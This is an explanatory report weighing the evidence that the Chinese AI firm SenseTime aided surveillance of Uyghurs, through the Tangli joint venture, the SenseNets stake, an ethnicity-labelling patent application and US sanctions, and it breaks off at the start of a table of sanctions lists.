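# SenseTime and Xinjiang: the Tangli joint venture and the Uyghur-identification allegations

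## What does SenseTime make, and what is it accused of in Xinjiang?

SenseTime is an artificial intelligence company based in Hong Kong and listed on the city's stock exchange. It has mainly made computer vision software, which finds and interprets faces, bodies, vehicles and events in pictures and video. Since 2019 journalists, researchers and the US government have linked the company to the surveillance of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people of Xinjiang, in north-west China. Some allegations concern Tangli, a "smart policing" venture in Xinjiang that SenseTime part-owned until 2019. Others concern ethnicity detection software, which labels people as Uyghur, Han or another ethnicity based on their appearance. SenseTime denies involvement in repression.

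### From university laboratory to city cameras

SenseTime grew out of the Multimedia Laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK). According to CUHK, Tang Xiao'ou, a professor there, set up the laboratory in 2001 and founded SenseTime with his team in 2014. SenseTime (2020) dated the laboratory to 1997 in a company profile, but its 2021 prospectus gives 2001. The founders specialised in deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from many examples rather than following hand-written rules. In the South China Morning Post's *Meet SenseTime, Hong Kong’s first hi-tech unicorn that no one’s heard of*, the chief executive, Xu Li, said that such algorithms, given enough data, could outdo people at tasks such as recognising faces.

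In the prospectus for its December 2021 share offering, SenseTime reported revenue of 3.4 billion yuan for 2020, up from 1.9 billion in 2018, with a net loss in each year. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan ranked it as China's largest supplier of computer vision software, with 11% of the market. Its products went into phones, cars, hospitals and office buildings. It also sold cities SenseFoundry, a platform that turns live video into alerts for officials. The number of cities using SenseTime's city software rose from 21 at the end of 2018 to 119, in China and abroad, by June 2021. The users were mainly municipal governments and their departments.

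SenseTime's public-sector customers have included several Chinese police departments, which have used its SenseFace and SenseTotem products to look for suspects in video footage. The count of 119 cities does not separate policing from other work, such as monitoring public facilities or tracking the effects of natural disasters. In its annual report for 2024, SenseTime (2025) emphasized generative AI, including office assistants and companionship products, but the Xinjiang allegations concern its older facial-recognition and video-surveillance business.

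### The campaign in Xinjiang

Xinjiang covers a sixth of China's territory and has nearly 26 million people. Uyghurs were over three-quarters of the population in 1953 and are now about 45%. Han Chinese, the country's majority group, are about 42%. Riots broke out in the regional capital, Urumqi, in 2009, and violent attacks followed in Xinjiang and elsewhere in China. In May 2014 the government began what it called a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism, which it linked to separatism and religious extremism. Controls became much tighter from 2016.

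The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), assessed the campaign using Chinese laws and official statistics, satellite images, leaked documents and 40 interviews. Twenty-six of the interviewees had been detained in Xinjiang or had worked in its detention and other facilities since 2016. The office based no finding on a leaked document alone. Interviewees described a rapid spread of checkpoints and of small street-corner posts known as "convenience police stations". One said that a drive that used to take two and a half hours now took nine. There were 7,629 of these police stations, according to a leaked speech attributed to China's minister for public security. OHCHR also cited reports that officers systematically stopped members of ethnic minorities at roadblocks and airports while other travellers passed through "green channels".

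The authorities also monitored people at home. From 2014 they sent 200,000 officials on regular visits to households, and later programmes placed officials in family homes for days at a time. *China’s Algorithms of Repression*, a Human Rights Watch report published in May 2019, says that police and other agencies collected DNA samples, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from all residents aged 12 to 65 and linked them to each person's national identity number.

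#### The Integrated Joint Operations Platform

A police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) combines much of this information. Human Rights Watch used procurement documents to trace the system's inputs, which include video cameras (some with face recognition), devices that record the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers, checkpoints, and the visitor registers of schools and housing compounds. The system sends warnings back to some checkpoints, where police can stop the person concerned.

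Human Rights Watch learned more from a phone app that officials use to communicate with the platform. It obtained a copy in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer the app. Officials used it mainly to enter personal data, such as height, blood type and the colour of a car, to report people or events they found suspicious, and to receive orders to investigate someone. Reasons for an investigation included using more electricity than normal, driving a car registered to another person and leaving one's registered area without permission. The app also marked 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

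Human Rights Watch concluded that the platform collects data on everyone in Xinjiang, and that most of the behaviour it flags is not overtly ethnic or religious. Much of the platform seemed to run on simple rules under which certain events trigger an investigation of the person involved. But the researchers had no password and did not connect to the servers, so the central system remained "largely a black box" to them. They knew what officials had to enter and check, but much less about how the platform analysed that information.

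According to procurement notices, a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor, supplied the IJOP. The IJOP app contained log-in code from Face++, a Chinese face recognition company and rival of SenseTime. Human Rights Watch found that this code did not work, and Face++ said it had no relationship with the platform. A company's name inside a police system is therefore a reason to ask further questions, but does not prove that the company sold the police anything.

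#### Detention, and how many people it affected

From April 2017, officials sent large numbers of people to what the government calls Vocational Education and Training Centres. The former detainees OHCHR interviewed had typically spent two to 18 months inside, under armed guard, and none could leave. A leaked list from one district, which OHCHR judged very likely to be authentic, gives reasons for detaining 311 people. The reasons include having too many children, wearing a veil or beard, and applying for a passport without then leaving the country.

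Nobody outside the government knows how many people the centres held. A UN committee on racial discrimination noted in 2018 that estimates ran from tens of thousands to over a million, and Human Rights Watch regarded figures of up to one million as credible. Other researchers used local records to estimate that around 10 to 20% of adults from ethnic minorities were held in the counties and townships they studied. The government declined to give a number, saying that people were "continuously coming and going". OHCHR could not confirm any total but concluded that the centres had held a substantial proportion of Xinjiang's Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim minorities, at least between 2017 and 2019.

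Xinjiang's ordinary courts also sentenced 8,136 people to more than five years in prison, life imprisonment or death in 2016, and 86,655 in 2017. These figures come from official reports and cover all crimes, so they do not show how many convictions were for terrorism or extremism.

### China's account and the UN assessment

The Chinese government presents all this as counter-terrorism. Its State Council Information Office wrote in *Vocational Education and Training in Xinjiang* (2019) that separatists and extremists had carried out several thousand attacks in the region between 1990 and the end of 2016, killing many civilians and several hundred police officers. According to the office, courts punish the small number of serious terrorists, while the centres rehabilitate people whose offences were minor, or who have finished a prison sentence and still pose a threat. Trainees study Chinese,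 law, a trade and "deradicalization". The office denied that the training restricts personal freedom or interferes with religious belief.

Officials announced in December 2019 that all the trainees had graduated. In *CPC Guidelines for Governing Xinjiang in the New Era* (2025), the same office still credited the government's policies with ending the attacks and dismissed Western charges of genocide and forced labour as "lies and absurd fallacies".

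OHCHR acknowledged the violence that led to the campaign but objected to China's response. It found the legal definitions of terrorism and extremism so vague that officials could punish ordinary religious practice, and that people had no free choice about entering the centres. It concluded that "serious human rights violations" had taken place and that the arbitrary and discriminatory detention may amount to crimes against humanity. China's mission to the UN rejected every accusation in a long rebuttal published alongside the assessment, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says*.

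The UN office was more guarded about surveillance technology. It wrote that available descriptions "suggest" a system developed in partnership with private security and technology companies, but the passage names none of them. It also urged surveillance companies to examine whether their products could contribute to discrimination or privacy violations. The assessment therefore supports the general charge that technology companies helped build the system, but evidence against any particular company has to come from other sources.

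### From a face to a name, or to an ethnic label

"Face recognition" can mean at least two different operations, and much of the argument about SenseTime depends on distinguishing them. Both begin the same way. The software finds a face in the picture, crops and straightens it, and passes it through a neural network, which turns the image into a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers. Engineers train the network on many photographs of many people until pictures of the same person produce similar vectors and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones.

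In face matching, the software compares the new vector with stored ones to establish who the person is. A common measure of similarity between two vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The closer the result is to 1, the more alike the faces. If it passes the operator's threshold, the system reports a match. The system may compare a face with a single photograph, as when a checkpoint checks a traveller against an identity card, or with a watchlist of millions. The IJOP app has a function that makes the first kind of comparison, checking whether a person's face fits the photo on an ID.

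Attribute classification assigns traits to a face or body without identifying the person. A developer first writes a list of permitted answers, such as "glasses" and "no glasses". People then label a large set of example pictures with those answers. During training, the software adjusts a set of weights until its answers match the human labels as often as possible. Given a new face, the classifier uses the face's vector to score every answer on the list and returns the one with the highest score, so it can only give answers that are on the list.

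Ethnicity detection is attribute classification in which the attribute is ethnic group. Healy (2021), in a paper for the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, describes the Uyghur version as a system trained to determine from facial features whether someone in an image or video is Uyghur. A system built to recognise individuals does not produce this label unless someone decides to make "Uyghur" a category, gathers faces to represent it and trains the software to pick them out. The label is still a guess from appearance, so the software will miss some Uyghurs and wrongly label some other people as Uyghur.

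An ethnic label on a police screen is good evidence that somebody built ethnicity detection, but that may not have been the company that made the face recognition software. Face vectors carry more information about appearance than is needed to tell two people apart, and a customer or contractor with access to them could train its own ethnic classifier on them.

Police can single out Uyghurs without ethnicity detection. Chinese identity cards state the holder's ethnicity, so a successful face match can lead to an official ethnic record. Ethnicity detection also lets police search hours of footage for anyone who looks Uyghur, or get an alert when such a person walks past, without knowing who they are.

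### Four claims that need different evidence

Critics and defenders of SenseTime often run together four claims about the company.

1. SenseTime part-owned a company that served Xinjiang's police. This concerns Tangli, which SenseTime set up in 2017 with Leon Technology, a surveillance contractor based in Urumqi. Corporate filings can settle the matter, and nobody has to inspect any software. The same kind of record covers SenseTime's former 49% stake in SenseNets, a separate surveillance company.

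2. Police in Xinjiang used SenseTime's software. A stake in Tangli makes this more likely but does not prove it, because a contractor can install another company's products. Equally, software can reach a region through a reseller when its maker owns nothing there. The useful evidence is contracts, tender documents, delivery records and the testimony of people who saw the systems running.

3. SenseTime developed ethnicity detection. The New York Times and IPVM, a US-based organisation that covers the video surveillance industry, have both published reports that bear on this. Product manuals, program code and lists of output labels are the relevant evidence. The claim could be true even if SenseTime had never sold the function to anyone.

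4. Police used SenseTime's ethnicity detection on Uyghurs. Proof would have to come from the users' side, in the form of police records, system logs or accounts from operators. It might concern a city thousands of kilometres from Xinjiang, since Uyghurs live and travel in other parts of China.

Denials need to be read as carefully as accusations, because denying one allegation may leave another unanswered. SenseTime can deny that it took part in repression and still have owned part of Tangli. A denial that its software was used in Xinjiang would not settle whether its engineers had ever trained a classifier to recognise Uyghurs.

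## What was Tangli, and what did SenseTime give up when it sold its stake?

Tangli was a small company in Urumqi that SenseTime and Leon Technology founded to sell products built on SenseTime's software, at first to the security market. SenseTime owned 51% of it and had sold its shares by April 2019. The sale ended SenseTime's part-ownership of a surveillance business in Xinjiang, but it does not show whether SenseTime's software stayed in use there.

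### The terms of the venture

Leon's board approved Tangli on 21 November 2017, and Leon announced it that evening. The name combines the characters *tang*, from SenseTime's Chinese name, Shangtang (商汤), and *li*, from Leon's, Li'ang (立昂). A stockbroker's note for investors, *携手商汤科技，AI赋能安防场景* (Tian Jiehua, 2017), summarised the terms.

| Partner | Cash | Share | What it was to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
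| SenseTime | 7.65 million yuan | 51% | Standard and custom products, technical solutions, and support before, during and after each sale |
| Leon | 7.35 million yuan | 49% | Sales channels, customer relationships, commercial proposals and engineering work |

The partners were to pay in the first 5 million yuan in proportion to their shares, so SenseTime owed 2.55 million. Even its full contribution of 7.65 million was only about 0.4% of its 2018 revenue. SenseTime's staff were also to adapt products for Tangli's customers and help with sales, so they would probably have known who the customers were.

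Leon wrote in its 2017 board report, *2017年度董事会工作报告* (2018), that the partners wanted to expand the AI market together inside and outside Xinjiang, and that Tangli would develop applications built on SenseTime's algorithms. Neither Leon nor Tian named a customer. Leon's report, published five months after the board approved the venture, mentions no contract that Tangli had won.

Tian wrote that Tangli would concentrate on security at first and hoped to become one of China's best suppliers of "intelligent security". Leon's existing business makes it likely that Tangli meant to sell to police, but the phrase does not prove it, because that market also includes systems for traffic, offices, banks and factories.

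### Leon's work for the authorities in Xinjiang

Leon listed its shares in Shenzhen in January 2017. In its board report, it told shareholders that the regional government's chief task that year was to preserve social stability, and that it had changed its strategy after studying the government's instructions. It set up a subsidiary in Kashgar, a mainly Uyghur city in southern Xinjiang, to take on "stability maintenance", an official term for preventing unrest and dissent. Leon carried out public-security monitoring projects in Kashgar and Aksu, and took on border surveillance in several areas, including Altay and Ili.

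Leon also reported that it was helping to build Kashgar's "integrated operations platform" (一体化作战平台). This is very probably the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the police data system, because the Chinese names differ only by the word for "joint" and the US Treasury has also said that Leon helped build that system. Human Rights Watch traced the system to a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, so Leon may have done local construction work rather than designed it.

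None of this shows that the platform used SenseTime's software. Leon was describing its work in 2017, and its board approved Tangli less than six weeks before the end of that year.

#### Did the partnership make Leon grow?

Leon's revenue rose 168% to 973 million yuan in 2017, and its profit rose 127% to 80 million. Tian expected more growth, citing strong demand in Xinjiang for stability maintenance and security. Leon's shares closed at 43.78 yuan on the day of the Tangli announcement, compared with a low of 5.46 yuan in the previous year.

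Darren Byler, an anthropologist who studies Xinjiang, has written about Leon's growth after it joined forces with SenseTime. Leon's financial accounts suggest that the partnership was not the main cause. Nearly all of the 2017 growth came before Tangli existed, and profit fell in 2018, when Tian had forecast 117 million yuan. The financial news service Gelonghui reported in *立昂技術(300603.SZ):2019年淨利預增193.95%-223.95%* that Leon expected to earn 122 to 134 million yuan in 2019, an increase of 194% to 224%. Leon must therefore have earned only about 41 million in 2018, roughly half as much as in 2017.

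Leon credited the 2019 recovery mainly to data-centre and telecom businesses it had bought. It also accepted a loss of about 90 million yuan to collect some long-term debts early. These figures cover the whole company, so Tangli could still have been profitable, but they don't show that the venture transformed Leon's finances.

#### Leon in 2026

Leon is still based in Urumqi and listed in Shenzhen. Wang Gang controls the company, according to *关于立昂技术股份有限公司向特定对象发行股票之保荐总结报告书* (2026), a report by CSC Financial, the investment bank that sponsored an earlier share issue. In July 2026 Leon was preparing to sell more shares, so it had to publish its regulatory history. Leon's *关于最近五年被证券监管部门和交易所采取监管措施或处罚及整改情况的公告* (2026) reported no penalties in the previous five years. But in February 2023 the securities regulator in Xinjiang had ordered Leon to correct several problems, including weak control over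 two companies it had acquired and booking some revenue before signing the contracts.

Leon has also kept an interest in AI. One of its subsidiaries put 21.2 million yuan into a fund set up to invest in Beijing Shengshu Technology, which develops AI video tools, according to Leon's *关于全资子公司与专业机构共同投资私募基金的进展公告* (2026). That is more than the two partners together had promised to invest in Tangli.

### The sale, and two errors about it

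The Financial Times reported on 15 April 2019 that SenseTime had sold its stake in Tangli, about 17 months after Leon's board approved the venture. The same week, the New York Times published its report on software that identifies Uyghurs.

Later accounts have confused Tangli with Leon. In the Fortune article *SenseTime postpones its Hong Kong IPO after Washington blocked U.S. investment*, Lau (2021) wrote that SenseTime had sold "a 51% stake in Xinjiang-based surveillance firm Leon Technology". The date Lau gave, six months before the US restrictions of October 2019, fits the Tangli sale, and 51% was SenseTime's share of Tangli. The sums also rule out a majority stake in Leon, which had a market value of about 4.5 billion yuan when it announced the venture. A 51% stake would have cost about 2.3 billion yuan, 300 times what SenseTime agreed to put into Tangli.

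The error matters because it presents SenseTime as the former majority owner of a company that was building police systems in Kashgar, when SenseTime was actually that company's partner in a separate and much smaller business.

In *Banned, But Not Broken*, an article for The Wire China, Hawkins (2020) wrote that SenseTime had left a "joint venture with Tangli Technology" and that Tangli did surveillance and data analysis for the Xinjiang police. But Tangli was the joint venture, and SenseTime's partner was Leon. If Hawkins mistook Tangli for the partner, the description of police work may apply to Leon instead, whose report to shareholders supports it. The description is therefore weak evidence that Tangli itself had police customers.

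Hawkins and Lau both report the sale without naming the buyer or the price. Leon is an obvious candidate because it was the only other founding shareholder, but that doesn't prove it bought the shares. Both writers present the sale as an attempt by SenseTime to distance itself from Xinjiang or from controversial business. This is their interpretation of the timing, and it is plausible, but neither quotes SenseTime giving that reason.

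### SenseNets and the exposed database

SenseTime had already left SenseNets, another surveillance company that it ran as a joint venture with the Chinese video processing company NetPosa. According to Hawkins, SenseTime sold its 49% stake a few months after announcing a research partnership with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in February 2018. Its spokesperson Kang Ho attributed the decision to "business considerations".

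Victor Gevers, a Dutch hacker who looks for privacy breaches, later discovered that SenseNets had left personal information unprotected on the internet for months. The data included the tracked locations of about 2.6 million people in Xinjiang, equivalent to a tenth of the region's population. Each person had an ethnic label, and 28%, or over 700,000 people, were Uyghurs. Gevers told Hawkins that the data was "clearly meant as a database for security purposes".

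The discovery is strong evidence that SenseNets held tracking data on a huge number of people. The database also included people who were not Uyghur, and Uyghurs made up a smaller share of it than of Xinjiang's population, which is about 45% Uyghur. The ethnicity labels do not prove that SenseNets used ethnicity detection. SenseNets could have taken them from official records, since identity cards state ethnicity.

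The leak is even weaker evidence about SenseTime, which had sold its shares before Gevers found the data. A former shareholder does not control how a company secures its servers. What SenseNets was doing before the sale matters more. If it was already tracking people in Xinjiang, SenseTime part-owned a company that did so, and may also have supplied the face matching. Hawkins does not say when the tracking began or whose software SenseNets used. Dated records from the database and SenseNets' supply contracts could show both.

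### What selling a stake ends

By selling its stake in Tangli, SenseTime gave up majority ownership and its claim to 51% of any future profit. It had also contributed products and technical support, which it could provide without owning shares. After the sale, SenseTime could have withdrawn its software or kept supplying Tangli as an ordinary customer. Tangli could also have kept using any software it had already installed. Any software licence would show what was allowed, and delivery and support records would show what happened.

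SenseTime continued to sell video analysis to cities after it sold its stake in Tangli. By its own count, several times as many cities were using its software in mid-2021 as before the sale.

#### Sales through third parties

A software maker can also supply the police indirectly. Typically, a police department invites bids for a complete surveillance system, and the winning contractor buys cameras, servers and software from several makers and installs them. The software maker's customer is then the contractor, so the police may not appear in its sales records. The public tender documents may name the contractor but not the software, so not finding SenseTime's name in police procurement records proves little about where its software is installed.

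SenseTime's chief executive, Xu Li, acknowledged to Bloomberg News about a month before the October 2019 restrictions that police used the company's technology after buying it through third parties, according to Hawkins. Kang said that some government contracts came through state-owned companies that focus on "smart-city applications". As Hawkins relays them, both statements concern China generally, and neither mentions Xinjiang. They show that SenseTime's technology reached police through intermediaries, but not that police in Xinjiang obtained its software this way.

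Hawkins reports several denials by SenseTime, including two about Xinjiang. The company denied doing business with the security forces there and insisted that its technology was not used in the region. The first denial could be true even if police in Xinjiang used SenseTime's software every day, because a contractor could have sold it to them. The second is much broader and hard to take literally, since SenseTime's customers included Xiaomi and OPPO, whose phones people use all over China. Presumably the company meant that its technology was not used for surveillance in Xinjiang.

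The German journalist Kai Strittmatter has reported that SenseTime admitted its technology was in use in Xinjiang. This would contradict the broader denial but not necessarily the narrower one. Its importance depends on whether the company meant use by the police or by someone else.

Tangli is also difficult to reconcile with the broader denial. SenseTime was the majority owner of a company in Urumqi set up to sell products based on SenseTime's algorithms, first to security customers. If nobody in Xinjiang used the software for surveillance, Tangli must have gone about 17 months without supplying it to any local security customer. That is possible, since Tangli was small and new and also planned to sell outside the region. SenseTime could make the denial much more convincing by publishing a list of Tangli's customers up to the date of the sale.

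## What is the evidence that SenseTime's software could identify Uyghurs?

The strongest public evidence is a patent application that SenseTime filed in July 2019, which describes searching images for people the software has labelled as Uyghur. Three months earlier, the New York Times had named SenseTime as one of several companies behind ethnicity detection software. Government tenders from the same period show wide demand for such software but not who supplied it. None of these sources identifies a police force that used SenseTime's software to pick out Uyghurs.

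### The New York Times report

On 14 April 2019 the New York Times published a report by the technology journalist Paul Mozur on Chinese police systems that look for Uyghurs. Mozur spoke to five people with direct knowledge of the systems and examined police databases, procurement documents and the companies' advertising, according to The China Project's *‘Automated racism’*. The software worked with networks of surveillance cameras and kept searchable records of Uyghurs' movements.

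Much of the report concerned places far from Xinjiang. Police were using the technology in the wealthy eastern cities of Hangzhou and Wenzhou and across the coastal province of Fujian. In Sanmenxia, a city in central China, a system checked whether residents were Uyghur 500,000 times in one month. This is a count of checks, so the same person could have been counted many times. It doesn't show how many Uyghurs the system found, or what the police did when it found one.

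Demand for the technology was growing, and almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought it since the start of 2018. Police in Shaanxi, for example, wanted a smart camera system that could "identify Uyghur/non-Uyghur attributes". Hong Kong Free Press' *Authorities using facial recognition tech track Uighur Muslims across China* (2019) noted that Mozur also posted a sample from a database of Uyghur faces, which came from a research paper on recognising them. Developers need collections like this to train software to detect ethnicity.

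The report named four AI start-ups, Yitu, Megvii, SenseTime and CloudWalk, as well as the camera maker Hikvision. Accounts of the allegation differ. The China Project wrote that the companies had worked on developing the technology, while IPVM wrote that the start-ups had "developed and advertised" it, a stronger claim because it implies they had something to sell. Both accounts discuss the companies as a group, and neither connects SenseTime to the system in Sanmenxia or to a particular advertisement or contract. The report is therefore good evidence that Chinese police used ethnicity detection, but weaker evidence about SenseTime's part in it.

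Hawkins reported the following year that SenseTime insisted its technology was not used in Xinjiang. That denial does not address this charge, because Hangzhou, Wenzhou and Sanmenxia are all outside the region.

The China Project noted that the Financial Times reported the Tangli sale the day after Mozur's article appeared and named Leon Technology as the buyer. Leon said that Tangli would keep to its existing plans and that Tangli's researchers had already mastered the most important technologies. Leon evidently expected the business to survive without SenseTime as an owner. It did not say whether those technologies included ethnicity detection.

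### What government buyers asked for

In November 2019 IPVM published a list of 12 government projects, dated from January 2018 to October 2019, that required ethnicity detection for Uyghurs. They were in 11 of China's provinces, regions and province-level cities, from Gansu in the north-west to Fujian on the coast, and none was in Xinjiang. Some may also be in Mozur's count, so adding the two totals could count some projects twice.

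Most of the buyers were police departments, but the list also includes a court in Guangxi and a unit of the paramilitary People's Armed Police in Qingdao. Another project was to modernise old housing estates in Suqian, Jiangsu.

Healy quotes some of the specifications in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (2021). The Suqian project required software to record each passer-by's age, sex and ethnicity, whether they wore glasses, and whether they were Uyghur. The Gansu specification called for automatic labels with two ethnic options, Han and Uyghur. Unless the supplier added another option, the Gansu system would have had to label a Tibetan as Han or Uyghur.

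#### The police standard behind the tenders

IPVM traced the requirement to a draft face recognition standard from China's Ministry of Public Security, which it had found in December 2017. The draft listed "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur" among the attributes a system should recognise and required only 70% accuracy.

The ministry never published that draft. But according to Healy, a national standard issued the same year said systems should be able to detect "ethnicity" and "skin color", without naming any ethnic group. Several later standards included similar provisions. These features are officially only "recommended", but a supplier of the standards advised treating that word as "mandatory". Healy argues that "ethnicity" in these documents is shorthand for Uyghur, and the wording of the tenders supports this.

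Some researchers conclude that any company selling face recognition to Chinese police must offer ethnicity detection. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch made this argument in BBC News' *Huawei patent mentions use of Uighur-spotting tech*, and Charles Rollet of IPVM told Asher-Schapiro the same in *Chinese tech patents tools that can detect, track Uighurs*. SenseTime had police customers, so by this reasoning it probably offered ethnicity detection.

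It is reasonable to suspect that SenseTime supplied the ethnicity detection, but the tenders cannot confirm it. A contractor could have bought face matching from SenseTime and ethnicity detection from someone else. IPVM cautioned that the documents do not make clear who provided that feature. A tender also records what a buyer wanted, which may not be what the contractor delivered.

The Chinese embassy in Washington told Asher-Schapiro that cameras in public places in Xinjiang did not "target any specific ethnicity". This denial does not cover the projects on IPVM's list, which were all in other parts of China.

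#### How many people would the software flag wrongly?

IPVM expected ethnicity detection to make serious errors. Glasses are easy to detect because they always sit in the same place on a face, but software often gets even a person's sex wrong. Ethnicity detection relies on subtler differences, and surveillance footage is often poor.

Suppose 1,000,000 people walk past a camera, 1,000 of them are Uyghur, and the software is right equally often about Uyghurs and everyone else. These numbers are invented for illustration.

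| | Right 70% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghurs flagged | 700 | 900 |
| Uyghurs missed | 300 | 100 |
| Other people flagged | 299,700 | 99,900 |
| Share of flagged people who are Uyghur | 0.23%, or 1 in 429 | 0.89%, or 1 in 112 |

Even at 90%, more than 99% of the people flagged are not Uyghur. There are 999 other people for every Uyghur in this crowd, so a small error rate among them produces far more flags than the Uyghurs do. Kazakhs and others whom the software confuses with Uyghurs would probably be wrongly flagged more often than other people.

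The result depends heavily on what share of the crowd is Uyghur. If 800 out of every 1,000 passers-by were Uyghur, as they might be in parts of southern Xinjiang, software that was right 70% of the time would flag 560 Uyghurs and 60 other people, so about 90% of its flags would be correct. The flags are therefore least reliable where Uyghurs are rare, as they are in the places on IPVM's list. Police there could reduce false alarms by having the software flag only the faces it scores as most likely to be Uyghur, but it would then miss more Uyghurs.

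A single accuracy figure can also mislead. In the crowd of a million, software that never flagged anyone would be right 99.9% of the time. Judging a figure such as 70% requires separate accuracy rates for Uyghurs and for other people.

Greater accuracy would not make the practice fair. A Han Chinese person stopped by mistake may be able to go free by showing police the ethnicity on their identity card. A Uyghur's card would confirm the software's flag, even though being Uyghur is not an offence. More accurate software would therefore expose more Uyghurs to police attention, while reducing mistaken stops of Han Chinese people.

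### The patent application of July 2019

SenseTime applied to patent a "method and device for retrieving images", according to ProPrivacy's *Huawei and other Chinese tech firms filed patents for AI tech*. IPVM found the application and shared it with BBC News, and both published their findings in January 2021.

The invention searches for people by their traits. The software gives each person "structured attribute tags", such as age group and ethnicity. A user can then enter a set of traits and find people whose tags match, without having a name or photograph. Healy quotes the application's example of a search for "a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard". BBC News reported that another example involves a Uyghur wearing a mask, and that the application presents such searches as a way to make "security protection" more efficient.

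The sunglasses and mask may be included because they make face matching harder. A search by tags could still produce a list of candidates when the software cannot identify someone. But covering part of the face would probably make the ethnic label less reliable too.

The application allows for dividing ethnicities "according to actual needs", as ProPrivacy quotes it. One suggested list of labels is Han, non-Han and unknown. The other is Han, Uyghur, non-Han, non-Uyghur and unknown. The second list is strange because its categories overlap, since every Uyghur is also non-Han. SenseTime's rival Megvii used the same list in an application filed a month earlier. The two companies are unlikely to have invented it independently, so they may both have taken it from a police specification or another common source. In that case the list may reflect what customers wanted rather than the labels in SenseTime's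 own code.

#### What SenseTime said about it

A SenseTime spokeswoman told BBC News that the references to Uyghurs were "regrettable". She said the company had begun to develop its AI code of ethics in mid-2019 and that the application predated the code. This explains little, because SenseTime filed the application at about the time it says it began work on the code, and three months after the New York Times report drew international attention to ethnicity detection.

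SenseTime gave CNN Business a fuller reply, quoted in ABC17 News' *China’s Huawei backtracks after filing for patent to identify Uyghur faces*. A spokesperson said that the reference to Uyghurs was an example "intended to illustrate the attributes the algorithm recognizes", and that SenseTime had not designed or intended it to discriminate. The company promised to update the patent "at the next available opportunity".

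It is unclear whether SenseTime ever amended its patent applications. The South China Morning Post's *US sanctions Chinese AI firm SenseTime, Xinjiang officials, citing human rights abuses* reports that the US Treasury still cited them in December 2021. That doesn't show they were unchanged, because amending an application does not remove the original text from the public record.

SenseTime also told IPVM that it wanted "facial recognition of all ethnicities without prejudice", ProPrivacy reported. Developers sometimes use ethnic labels to check that face matching works equally well for different groups, but that would not explain the application's examples, in which someone uses the label to search for a Uyghur.

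#### What a patent application can prove

A patent application's claims define what the applicant wants exclusive rights over, and its description explains the invention, usually with examples. If "Uyghur" appeared in the claims, SenseTime would have been seeking rights over a method that specifically included the label, whereas in the description it could be one of many possible uses. Healy and BBC News quote the examples without saying which part they come from. SenseTime's reply called the reference an illustration, which suggests it was in the description.

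In either place, the wording is strong evidence that people at SenseTime considered searching for Uyghurs a suitable use of the invention, but it does not prove that they built the software. Companies often apply for patents on things they never sell, and list many possible uses to make the patent as broad as possible. Baidu, a Chinese internet company, mentioned ethnicity in its own patent application, though not Uyghurs. It told BBC News that such notes illustrate a technique and do not represent its "expected implementation".

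IPVM's Conor Healy was unconvinced by the companies' explanations. In a comment to CNN Business that ABC17 News carried, he asked why a company would file such a patent and spend hours training a computer to detect someone's race. By Healy's account, developing ethnicity detection for Uyghurs requires thousands of pictures of Uyghur faces and probably thousands of hours of labour. A few sentences in a patent application take almost no effort to write, so they do not show that SenseTime did this work.

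SenseTime's reply referred to "the attributes the algorithm recognizes". Taken literally, this means that an existing algorithm could recognise those attributes, including Uyghur ethnicity. The phrase may be careless, since a spokesperson could easily describe a proposed system in the present tense. But in its published replies about the patent, SenseTime denied intending to discriminate and did not deny developing ethnicity detection. Megvii, by contrast, said it "has not developed and will not develop or sell" ethnic-labelling products.

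### Evidence about other companies

Megvii's denial is hard to reconcile with a confidential report that IPVM found on the website of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. The report, dated January 2018, describes tests of Megvii's face recognition system on Huawei equipment. It lists a "Uyghur alarm" among the basic functions and records that the alarm passed, according to Healy. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* quotes Huawei's reply that this was "simply a test" and includes its statement that the system had not been used in the real world.

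Hikvision went further and used its Chinese website to advertise a camera that could distinguish Uyghurs from Han Chinese. It claimed at least 90% accuracy for this and other attributes, such as sex and glasses. Hikvision deleted the page, which had been online for about seven months, after IPVM asked about it.

Healy also describes technical guides from several other companies. Dahua, China's second-largest surveillance manufacturer, listed "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur" among the outputs of a software kit for programmers. A kit from the camera maker Tiandy offered four racial labels: yellow, black, white and "the Uyghurs". Alibaba's cloud division had a function to check whether a face was Uyghur, intended at least partly for moderating online images.

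All these documents describe a function that someone had tested, advertised or offered to programmers. For SenseTime, Healy cites only the patent application. This makes the case against SenseTime weaker than the one against Hikvision, Dahua or Megvii, but it doesn't clear the company. IPVM found several of the documents because companies had left them on public websites. If SenseTime had a similar guide but kept it private, the public evidence would look the same.

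### Later signs of use

Ethnicity detection was still available after the New York Times report. Healy reports that in a December 2019 document, Dahua promised police "real-time Uyghur warnings" from Heart of City, its software for managing city surveillance. The system could automatically alert police if a camera detected someone who appeared to be Uyghur. In another document, from March 2020, Dahua listed "Uyghurs with hidden terrorist inclinations" among the groups the software could track, without explaining how anyone would identify them.

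IPVM later found a $6 million government contract that specified ethnicity detection for Uyghurs. The supplier, Hikvision, had assured people for years that it no longer sold the function, according to IPVM's *Hikvision Uyghur Detection Investigated By The China Project*.

Neither finding implicates SenseTime. Finding software that labelled people as Uyghur in a system built by Leon, SenseTime's former partner, would not implicate it either, because the software could have come from Dahua. Leon also worked with Dahua, and in 2017 the two companies won a $61 million surveillance project in Qiemo, a county in southern Xinjiang, according to Healy.

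## What did the United States do, and how has SenseTime answered?

The US government has put SenseTime on three lists. The Commerce Department restricted exports to one SenseTime company in 2019, and the Treasury restricted American investment in SenseTime in 2021, both citing the treatment of Uyghurs. In 2025 the Pentagon added SenseTime to a list of "Chinese military companies" for reasons unrelated to Xinjiang. SenseTime rejects the accusations, but its replies contain little that outsiders can check.

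| List | Date | Company named | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
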